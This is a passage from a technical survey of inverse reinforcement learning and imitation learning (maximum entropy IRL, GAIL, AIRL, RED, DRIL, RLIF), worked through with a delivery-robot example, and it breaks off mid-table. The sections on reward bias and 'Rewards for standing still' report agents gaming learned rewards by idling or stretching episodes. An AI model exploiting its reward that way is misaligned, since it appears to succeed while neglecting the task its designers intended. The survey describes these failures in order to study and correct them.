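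Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can perform as well as the demonstrator without identifying her reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The *feature expectations* of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

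$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The weights don't change along the way, so the expected return is simply $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. If they differ slightly, the difference in return is also small:

$$\left|\theta \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta \cdot \mu_E\right| \le \|\theta\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|$$

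where $\mu_E$ stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The agent can therefore aim to match $\mu_E$, which it can estimate by averaging over the demonstrations. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose any starting policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Set the reward weights to the difference between $\mu_E$ and the closest match so far, so that the agent earns reward for whatever it has done too little of.
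3. Find the best policy for this reward by reinforcement learning.
4. Mix the new policy with the previous match to get closer to $\mu_E$, and return to step 2 unless the remaining distance is small enough.

Suppose the owner takes route B nine times and route A once. Her trips average 4.8 steps, with 0.1 of a step on the rug. If the robot starts with route A and can choose only among the three routes, the first three rounds look like this:

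| Round | Reward per step | Extra reward per rug step | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −0.90 | C |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.42 | B |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.03 | A |

In round 1 the robot earns reward for walking further, because the owner's trips were longer than route A. In round 2 the extra penalty for a rug step is about four times the penalty for an ordinary step, and in round 3 it almost disappears. The robot's mixture of routes still approaches the owner's, with B nine times in ten and A once. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. If B were blocked, the robot would take C under the first reward and A under the third, and there is no reason to trust either reward.

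The paper also proves a bound on how many demonstrations are enough, but the algorithm needs far fewer in practice. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 1 out of a possible return of 10, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. In a highway simulator with 15 features, one two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate a driving style. One of the authors demonstrated five styles, including careful driving and deliberately hitting other cars. The authors inspected the candidate policies, picked one for each style, and judged that the algorithm had reproduced all five. In the style that aimed for collisions, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the algorithm assigned a small positive reward to hitting them.

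Abbeel and Ng also compared their method with copying the expert, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares where a few regions carried rewards. Their agent approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than an agent that repeated the expert's action in states the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. Two other copying methods, which used one rule for each region, never reached the expert's level because their policies were too crude. These baselines were weak, and the inverse method also had an exact planner with a model of how the grid worked. The result still shows why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. The agent had to learn at most 64 numbers, one for each region, and the planner used them to choose actions for all 16,384 squares.

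### A probability for every reward

One way to deal with the ambiguity is to keep all the rewards that fit and give each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the learner assumes before seeing any demonstrations. They model the demonstrator's choice in each state with the Boltzmann formula, applied to the optimal action values $Q^*$ under the candidate reward:

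$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of rewards under which the demonstrated actions were likely.

Suppose the robot considers $w = 2$, 4, 6 and 8 equally likely, and then the owner takes route B ten times in a row. With $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities become about 0.001, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, so the average $w$ is 6.6. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average reward also minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true one, so the robot should take route C when B is blocked. But the average depends heavily on the largest value in the prior, because demonstrations that avoid the rug cannot rule out an extreme dislike of it.

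In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The demonstrators were simulated agents that were good but not optimal. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation, because it explores the space of rewards by random sampling and must track the best policy as it goes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated the approach only in relatively simple environments.

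### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity differently. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrated feature counts, but most also favour some trajectories for reasons unrelated to the features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no such preferences.

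Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. If actions have predictable outcomes, the problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

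$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\left(\theta \cdot f(\tau')\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational choice formula again, with $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ as the return and $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. The multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of a reward function.

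To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the model's expected feature count, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\,f(\tau) = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s\,\phi(s)$$

where $D_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. The gradient is the demonstrated feature count minus the expected one. If the person entered a kind of state more often than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the reward for that kind of state. At the maximum the counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about returns applies here as well. In a deterministic task the objective has no inferior local maxima where the search could get stuck.

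Listing every trajectory is impossible in all but tiny tasks, because their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues calculate the visits in two passes:

1. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm gives each state a number $Z_s$, the sum of the exponentiated returns of all paths that start there. It builds this sum from the numbers of the next states, and it records the share $Z_{s,a}$ that belongs to paths starting with action $a$.
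2. The probability of each action is its share of the total, $P(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
3. Working forwards from the starting state, the algorithm uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent is to be in each state at each step. Adding up the steps gives $D_s$.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the calculation to trajectories of different lengths. The running time grows linearly with the length of the longest demonstration.

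### What ten demonstrations say about the rug

Suppose again that the owner takes route B nine times and route A once, so that her average rug count is 0.1. The robot knows that each step costs 1 and has to infer only $w$, with $\beta = 1$. At $w = 0$ the model takes route A with probability 0.87, far more than the demonstrated 0.1, so the algorithm raises $w$. It stops when the two match:

$$\frac{e^{-(3+w)}}{e^{-(3+w)} + e^{-5} + e^{-7}} = 0.1$$

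The solution is $w \approx 4.07$, close to the true value of 4. The model also predicts that the owner takes route C about 11% of the time, although she never did. Because the penalty for each step is fixed at 1, the model cannot represent her avoiding long routes more reliably than this.

The estimate depends on the assumed reliability $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the same ten trips give $w \approx 3.09$, because a more careful owner would rarely take route A by mistake, so her one trip across the rug counts for more. If the trolley now blocks route B, the robot takes A under this estimate and C under the earlier one.

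If all ten demonstrations take route B, the demonstrated rug count is zero. The model's count is positive for every finite $w$, so the gradient points towards a larger $w$ and the estimate grows without limit. Yet an owner who takes route A once in ten trips on average has a 35% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. A simple remedy is to require the counts to match only approximately, which amounts to penalising the size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1, the estimate again stops at $w \approx 4.07$.

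### Whole paths and chance outcomes

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's model assigns them to actions one at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good roads from one place to another, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each road a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the separate road one half and the other two one quarter each, and these probabilities can change when the trip is reversed.

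Comparing whole paths can give wrong predictions when chance affects the outcome. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a safe path to a goal with reward 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The original formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the formula predicts that it takes the shortcut, though the safe path has a far higher expected return.

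In later work, Ziebart replaced the entropy of the whole trajectory with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The resulting model computes values much as ordinary planning does, but with a softened maximum:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

This model chooses actions with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, and the expectation over $s'$ now includes the bad outcomes at their true probabilities. The gradient is still the difference between demonstrated and expected counts. If outcomes are certain, the model gives the same results as the original one.

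### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict drivers' routes. They recorded the positions of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which served as the states. After removing trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Each model received the start and destination of a trip and had to predict the route.

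| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice of single actions, best version | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model fits a reward that makes the demonstrated route clearly better than all others. Maximum entropy was significantly better than every alternative, but its lead over the best of them was small. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning any reward at all.

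A later experiment is closer to a test against behaviour cloning. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* compares the same team's reward model with Markov models, which predict the next turn directly from the destination and drivers' past turns. The routes they predicted shared about 62% of their distance with the real routes, less than the fastest route did. The reward model reached 82.6% with added information about the time of day, accidents and congestion. An earlier version had reached 78.8% without that information, so the additions explain only part of the gap.

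The reward model has an advantage over a table of turns because it uses the same weights for all trips. A dislike of left turns learned from a driver's trips to the airport also helps predict her route to the station, whereas the table needs separate examples for each destination. The method still suits route planning. Barnes and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a scaled-up method related to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning improved route quality in Google Maps by 16 to 24%.

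### Neural rewards and sampled trajectories

The taxi model needed a complete map of the roads and features chosen by a programmer. A neural network can learn the features instead. If $r_\theta$ is any differentiable reward function, the gradient has the same form, with $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$ in place of the features. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy argument no longer applies to such rewards, although they seem to work well in practice.

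The map is harder to replace. Every change in the reward changes the expected visits, and in a large task with unknown dynamics the agent can't calculate them. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *guided cost learning*, published in 2016, estimates them from sampled trajectories instead. If a policy produces trajectory $\tau_j$ with probability $q(\tau_j)$, then

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\left(r_\theta(\tau_j)\right)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

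where $r_\theta(\tau_j)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The same weights give the expected gradient.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the samples. If the delivery robot takes route A in 99% of its practice runs, the samples will often include no run on route B, and when one does appear, it will have a very large weight in the estimate. Guided cost learning therefore keeps training the policy on the current reward, so that the samples move towards the trajectories that contribute most to the estimate. Finn and colleagues used it to teach a real robot to place dishes in a rack and to pour from a cup.

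### GAIL: a classifier in place of the features

Abbeel and Ng remarked that with a separate feature for each state and action, their method could represent any reward. Matching all these features means matching the demonstrator's entire visitation distribution. *Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does this approximately by training two neural networks against each other. A classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the agent, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning to make the classifier wrong:

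$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

Ho and Ermon also add a small bonus for random behaviour. For a fixed policy, the best classifier is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho^\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's visitation distribution. If the owner crosses the rug on 10% of her trips and the robot does so on 50% of an equal number, the classifier gives a rug step a probability of $0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$ of being hers. The first step along route B gets $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$. With $\log D$ as its reward, the robot earns −1.79 for the rug and −0.44 for setting off along B, so it shifts towards B. When it behaves just like the owner, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

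Because the agent practises, it learns what happens after its own mistakes, so small errors need not compound as they can in behaviour cloning. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained agents rather than people as demonstrators. For simulated bodies such as a hopper and a four-legged "ant", they gave GAIL 4 to 25 demonstrations, each reduced to about 50 state-action pairs, and it reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance at every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with 80 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning stayed below 60% of the demonstrator's performance even with 240. But cloning needed less data than GAIL on a task that involved reaching for a target with a simple arm.

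GAIL needs fewer demonstrations but much more practice, which is a serious drawback on a physical robot. Training can also be unstable, because each network's target changes whenever the other improves. If the classifier becomes nearly perfect, it rejects everything the agent does with almost equal confidence, and the agent can no longer tell which changes would help. With camera images, the classifier may distinguish the agent from the demonstrator by a difference in lighting that the agent can't influence.

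The form of the reward causes a less obvious problem. Since $\log D$ is never positive, the agent can gain by ending an episode early. The common alternative $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so the agent can gain by prolonging the episode. This bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper, for example, is a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues, cited by Gleave and Toyer, observed that a constant positive reward for every step produces behaviour that looks competent, without any information from demonstrations.

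### AIRL and rewards that transfer

When GAIL succeeds, its classifier no longer distinguishes the rug from the floor, so it leaves no useful reward for a changed task. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, or AIRL, by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), tries to recover one by giving the classifier a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Once the agent matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half, so $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) bases its account of AIRL on the maximum-causal-entropy model of the demonstrator, under which $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the soft advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. In a deterministic task, this advantage is the true reward plus a shaping term $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$.

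The shaping term does no harm in the original task, but it can mislead an agent when the dynamics change and the learned reward depends on the action. Suppose a technician reassembles the delivery robot with its steering reversed. A reward that has absorbed the advantage still favours the command "north" at the start, although this command now sends the robot south. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

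$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

If the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ can learn the reward while $h$ learns the value. The robot can then discard $h$ and learn to steer again with $g$ as its reward. Fu and colleagues tested this by moving a wall in a maze and disabling two legs of the simulated ant. Retraining with the reward from AIRL worked in both cases, while policies copied with GAIL failed.

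Gleave and Toyer report that AIRL has also succeeded on standard simulated control tasks and some Atari games, but that many of the key results behind it hold only in deterministic environments. Even there, $g$ can match the true reward only up to a constant, and demonstrations may leave other differences unresolved.

### When a reward adds something to copying

Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, inferring a reward extracts no more from demonstrations than behaviour cloning does if the reward may be any function of state and action. For any policy $\pi$, the learner can set $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and a person with this reward would follow exactly $\pi$ under the model. Maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions over all rewards is therefore the same as maximising it over all policies, which is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

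Any advantage over cloning has to come from another source. The taxi-driver model benefited from a reward with few weights and a map that let it plan to any destination, while GAIL's agents benefited from practising in the environment. A clone needs these less when it has plenty of varied demonstrations, and the robot successes that Zhang and colleagues discuss in their work on action chunking came from cloning.

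Language models are a good test case because the dynamics are known and deterministic, since each new token is added to the end of the text. Supervised fine-tuning clones human-written answers token by token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the same kind of data. The method keeps the log loss of ordinary fine-tuning and adds a term that ties the value of each partial text to the value of the text one token later, so the model also learns from what follows each choice. The main advantage they found over ordinary fine-tuning was that the models kept more variety in their answers while performing well on the task. Some of the benefit remained even when the model trained only on the fixed set of human answers and generated no text of its own.

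## Rewards from prediction error on demonstrations

GAIL keeps retraining its classifier as the agent's behavior changes, so the reward changes throughout training. Learning would be simpler if the demonstrations provided a fixed reward before the agent started training. A programmer can get such a reward by training a model on the demonstrations alone, leaving it unchanged afterwards, and rewarding the agent wherever the model's *prediction error* is low. Neural networks usually predict well on inputs like their training data and badly on others, so a low error suggests that the agent is doing something the demonstrator also did.

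Exploration bonuses use the same error with the opposite sign. In *random network distillation* (Burda et al., 2018), a model trains on the states the agent has already visited. The agent earns a bonus where the model's error is high, because high error indicates that a state is new.

### Distilling a random network

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, turned this exploration bonus into a reward for imitation. Their algorithm, RED, works as follows:

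1. Create a *target network* $f$ with random weights, which converts a state and action into a list of numbers. Its weights never change.
2. Train a second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, to produce the same numbers for the states and actions in the demonstrations.
3. Define the reward for any state and action by the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$r(s,a) = \exp\left(-\sigma\,\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2\right)$$

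4. Train the agent on this reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The target's outputs have no meaning. They only give the predictor something to learn that it can't guess without data.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot always takes route B, and that after training the squared error is 0.01 for the first step along B and 0.5 for a step onto the rug. With $\sigma = 10$, the robot earns $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ for the step along B and $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$ for the step onto the rug. With $\sigma = 1$, the rewards would be 0.99 and 0.61, so the robot would lose little by stepping onto the rug. With $\sigma = 1000$, it would earn almost nothing even on route B. Wang and colleagues choose $\sigma$ so that the reward for most demonstrated steps is close to 1.

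### What the error estimates

Wang and colleagues interpret this reward as an estimate of the *support* of the expert's policy, the set of states and actions that the expert can produce. If there are only a few possible actions and the expert always takes the same one in a given state, a reward of 1 inside this set and 0 outside it is enough for exact imitation. Such a reward wouldn't work for a steering angle, because an agent exploring at random would almost never hit the right angle and would learn nothing from near misses. The exponential formula avoids this by giving almost the full reward to angles close to the expert's.

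A linear example shows why the error grows outside the support. Each of the robot's steps has two features, its distance $x$ from the destination and a number $y$ that is 1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. The random target is $3x + 2y$, and the predictor is $ax + by$, with both weights starting at zero. The owner never crosses the rug, so $y$ is always 0 in the data, and training moves $a$ to 3 but never changes $b$. The predictor is then exact for everything the owner does, but its squared error on the rug is $2^2 = 4$.

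If the target's random weight for $y$ had been 0.01, the error would have been only 0.0001 and RED would have treated the rug as familiar. RED therefore combines the errors of many random outputs, which are unlikely to all have such small weights for $y$. For kernel methods, a class of models with well-understood mathematics, a related estimate provably approaches the true support as the amount of data grows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network version lacks this guarantee.

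### Results against adversarial imitation

Wang and colleagues compared RED with GAIL on five simulated control tasks, using four demonstrations from a trained agent per task. The table shows the average return and its spread.

| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reacher | −32 ± 40 | −10 ± 5 |
| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 |
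| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 |

RED's results varied much less, probably because its reward was fixed. But on HalfCheetah and Ant it had to start from a behaviour-cloned policy, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages the agent to explore more.

RED's clearest success was in a driving simulator, where a person drove once down a straight track with randomly placed obstacles. Every method started from a policy cloned from this one drive. On the 7,485-unit track, RED's cars then covered an average of 4,825 units before a collision, compared with 795 for GAIL and 1,033 for the cloned policy. RED also penalized ending an episode in an unfamiliar situation, such as a crash, so the fixed reward may not explain the whole difference.

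An independent comparison, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), was less favourable to RED. It gave every algorithm the same budget for tuning its settings and tested them on four simulated robots. RED did much better than GAIL on two robots, slightly worse on a third and much worse on the fourth, HalfCheetah. Plain behaviour cloning beat RED on three of the four. Only GMMIL did consistently well. It rewards the agent for the average similarity of its behaviour to the demonstrations, but it needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory. All methods that train an agent on a reward may have been at a disadvantage, because the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm was weak. On one robot, it reached only about half the demonstrator's return even when it trained on the true reward.

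### Next states, video and disagreement

RED requires the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't show. *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a model to predict the expert's next state from the states before it. The agent gets more reward the closer its next state is to the prediction. Using 15 videos of five people playing the first stage of Super Mario Bros., the agent learned faster than agents rewarded for curiosity or for the game score. In a robot-arm task where the demonstrator's actions were available, behaviour cloning worked better than a version of the reward that used those actions.

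VIPER, by Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same idea to large video models. Such a model gives a probability for each possible next frame $x_{t+1}$, and the agent's reward is

$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

where the second term is an exploration bonus. If the predicted probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width, the logarithm is just the negative squared error, up to scale and a constant.

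The exploration bonus is needed because the most likely sequence may look nothing like the demonstrations. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of about −511. A typical sequence, with 600 heads and 400 tails, has a lower log-probability of about −673, so an agent that maximised likelihood alone would choose heads every time.

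The tests of VIPER covered 28 simulated control tasks and Atari games. The demonstration videos came from trained agents and planning programs rather than people. VIPER outperformed an adversarial method that learned from the same kind of videos. On robot-arm tasks with very sparse rewards, it also outperformed an agent trained on the true reward.

*Disagreement-regularised imitation learning* (DRIL), which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead detects unfamiliar situations by the disagreement among several behaviour clones, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The clones choose similar actions where there is plenty of data. If five clones propose steering values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the variance is 0.0002, but if they propose −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, it is about 0.23. The agent earns +1 if the variance is below a threshold and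 −1 otherwise, and it also keeps training on the demonstrations.

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tested DRIL on a car-racing game with camera images. With a single demonstration, DRIL scored 61% or 112% higher than the best clone, depending on the expert. With 20 demonstrations the advantage shrank, and in one of the two settings a clone beat DRIL by about 7%. These figures overstate DRIL's performance because the researchers used the true game score to pick the best policy from each training run. Arulkumaran and Lillrank found DRIL only about as good as RED, though they left out DRIL's continued training on demonstrations.

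### Rewards for standing still

An agent rewarded for low prediction error can often earn that reward by doing nothing. In Super Mario Bros., no enemies appear until Mario moves, so the next frame is easy to predict if he stands still. The first agent that Kimura and colleagues trained earned reward by staying at the start. They solved this by changing the reward to $\max(0,\ 0.025 - \text{error})$, with the threshold calculated from the reward for standing still. The method needs this kind of adjustment for each task, and no single version of the reward worked in all four test environments.

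VIPER had the same problem with robot arms. The arms started slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames were almost identical and the video model assigned a high probability to a motionless arm. Training on every fourth frame made the movement visible and largely solved the problem.

RED can also reward waiting more than finishing the task, because its reward is never negative. Suppose the owner usually waits briefly before she sets off, so waiting at the start is familiar and earns 0.9 per step. Delivering the parcel by route B takes five steps and earns at most 4.5 if each step also earns 0.9. Waiting forever with $\gamma = 0.99$ earns $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$. RED's penalty for unfamiliar endings does not prevent this. As with the non-negative version of GAIL's reward, this bias towards long episodes may inflate RED's results on Hopper.

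DRIL's negative rewards discourage lingering in unfamiliar states, but not waiting where the clones agree. The version that Petrazzini and Antonelo used multiplies the variance by the square of the agent's action, or by a similar expression when there are several controls. A car that neither steers nor uses its pedals therefore always receives +1, even when the clones disagree strongly.

### When the reward is the same everywhere

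RED depends on the predictor being wrong outside the demonstrations. If training recovered the target's weights exactly, the error would be zero everywhere and every action would earn a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training did not do this in their experiments. The reward could also become flat if the expert acts partly at random and might take any action in any state, because with unlimited data the support would include everything. Wang and colleagues reply that behaviour cloning would be good enough with that much data.

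DRIL's reward became nearly flat in some of the car-racing experiments. When the agent's policy could only produce steering values within the car's limits, the clones' disagreement stayed below the threshold almost everywhere, and the agent earned +1 for nearly everything it did. It could then increase its total reward mainly by staying on the track, where the episode could continue.

A beginner can also face a flat reward close to zero. If nothing it does resembles the expert, the exponential in RED's formula reduces all its rewards to almost nothing, and it can't tell whether it is improving. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, address this by combining the imitation reward with an exploration bonus. They train one predictor on the expert's behaviour and another on the agent's own. In their experiments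 the reward is

$$R = \sigma\left(-0.8\, b_E + 0.2\, b_\pi\right)$$

where $b_E$ and $b_\pi$ are mainly the squared errors of the two predictors, with a correction for how often each situation occurs in the data. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and two situations are equally unlike the expert's, with $b_E = 2$. One is familiar to the agent, with $b_\pi = 0.1$, and the other is new, with $b_\pi = 1.5$. Their rewards are −1.58 and −1.30, so the agent has a reason to try the new one. The formula also leaves out the exponential, so large errors still produce different rewards.

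The predictors work inside a *world model*, a set of networks that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts how the agent's actions change that code. With 100 demonstrations from a trained agent, the method succeeded in 81% to 99% of attempts on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 2% to 58%, and an adversarial method with a similar world model in 12% to 79%. For complicated bodies, the method failed completely when it used the raw observations instead of the compressed code.

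*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also starts from a frozen random network but learns the reward together with the agent, using an adversarial objective. The reward therefore changes during training, as it does in GAIL but not in RED.

### Labelling old recordings

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't practise in a simulator, so it can't spend its time there standing still, but it needs a reward for every recorded step. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, train RED's pair of networks on an expert's state transitions, without the actions. They then use the negative squared error as the reward for each step in a larger dataset of mixed quality, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data.

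With one expert trajectory per task, this method, ReLOAD, scored a total of 733 on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, compared with 692 for the same learning algorithm using the true rewards. Labelling took less than a minute. But Chaudhary and Behera chose the expert trajectory by its true return, so the method still relied on someone knowing which trajectory was best.

The paper also presents a theorem that the average error is higher on the mixed data than on the expert's data. The theorem assumes that the error is higher on some part of the non-expert data, but the proof wrongly extends this to all of it. Suppose the expert's transitions make up half of the mixed data and have an average error of 1, while the average error is 2 on another tenth of the mixed data and 0 on the rest. The assumptions hold, but the average error on the mixed data is only 0.7. The theorem therefore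 doesn't rule out a predictor that generalises too well, and the evidence for the method is its test results.

### Resemblance and success

Resemblance to an expert can be a useful guide to success. In the driving simulator, RED's reward was close to zero just before a collision, because the human driver had never come that close to an obstacle. But RED copies a bad demonstrator just as behaviour cloning does. If the owner always takes route C, a robot gets less reward for trying route B, even though B is better.

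The reward can also depend on details unrelated to good behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues used videos of the Atari game Pong in which the expert's opponent never scored. Once the opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard no longer matched any demonstration and the agent's play became erratic. Covering the scoreboard during the video model's training made play more stable, but someone first had to identify the scoreboard as the problem.

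Low prediction error also doesn't show why the expert avoided something, so a reward that achieves it may still rank A and C wrongly when route B is blocked. In the linear example, the error on the rug came from a random weight of 2, which would have been the same whether the owner hated wheel marks or had never noticed them.

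## Corrections and interventions while the agent acts

A demonstration shows only what the owner does while she controls the delivery robot. When the robot makes a mistake while acting on its own, she can intervene by taking over or pushing it.

Suppose the robot collects its parcel and sets off along route A, and the owner grabs the controls as its wheels touch the rug. The timing of her takeover shows that she disliked the situation the robot had got into, and her steering shows one way out of it. Because she didn't intervene earlier, she probably had no objection to what the robot was doing until then, although she may just have been slow to react. Algorithms differ in how much of this information they use and how reliable they assume it is.

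### Copying the corrections

DAgger's experts have to label actions without being in control. If the software instead switches control back and forth between expert and policy, the steering seems to lag, and people start to overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore left the switching to the human:

1. A policy cloned from demonstrations drives while the expert watches.
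2. The expert takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy.
3. The software adds the expert's actions during these recoveries to the training data.
4. The agent trains a new policy on all the data and returns to step 2.

The algorithm learns only from the corrective actions. The takeover merely determines what the software records, and the silence before it goes unused.

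Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. Every policy started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. They also tested the three policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They caution that they collected too little driving data for these differences to be statistically reliable.

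### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision sets a poor example of driving, but her need to intervene is informative. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats interventions as a reward signal. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. Since the values of earlier actions include later penalties, the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The person's own actions also go into the data, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

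In simulation, Luo and colleagues used trained policies of varying quality as experts. A separate value function determined when these experts took over, usually when their action was clearly better than the agent's. The table shows results with the weakest experts, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Expert | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
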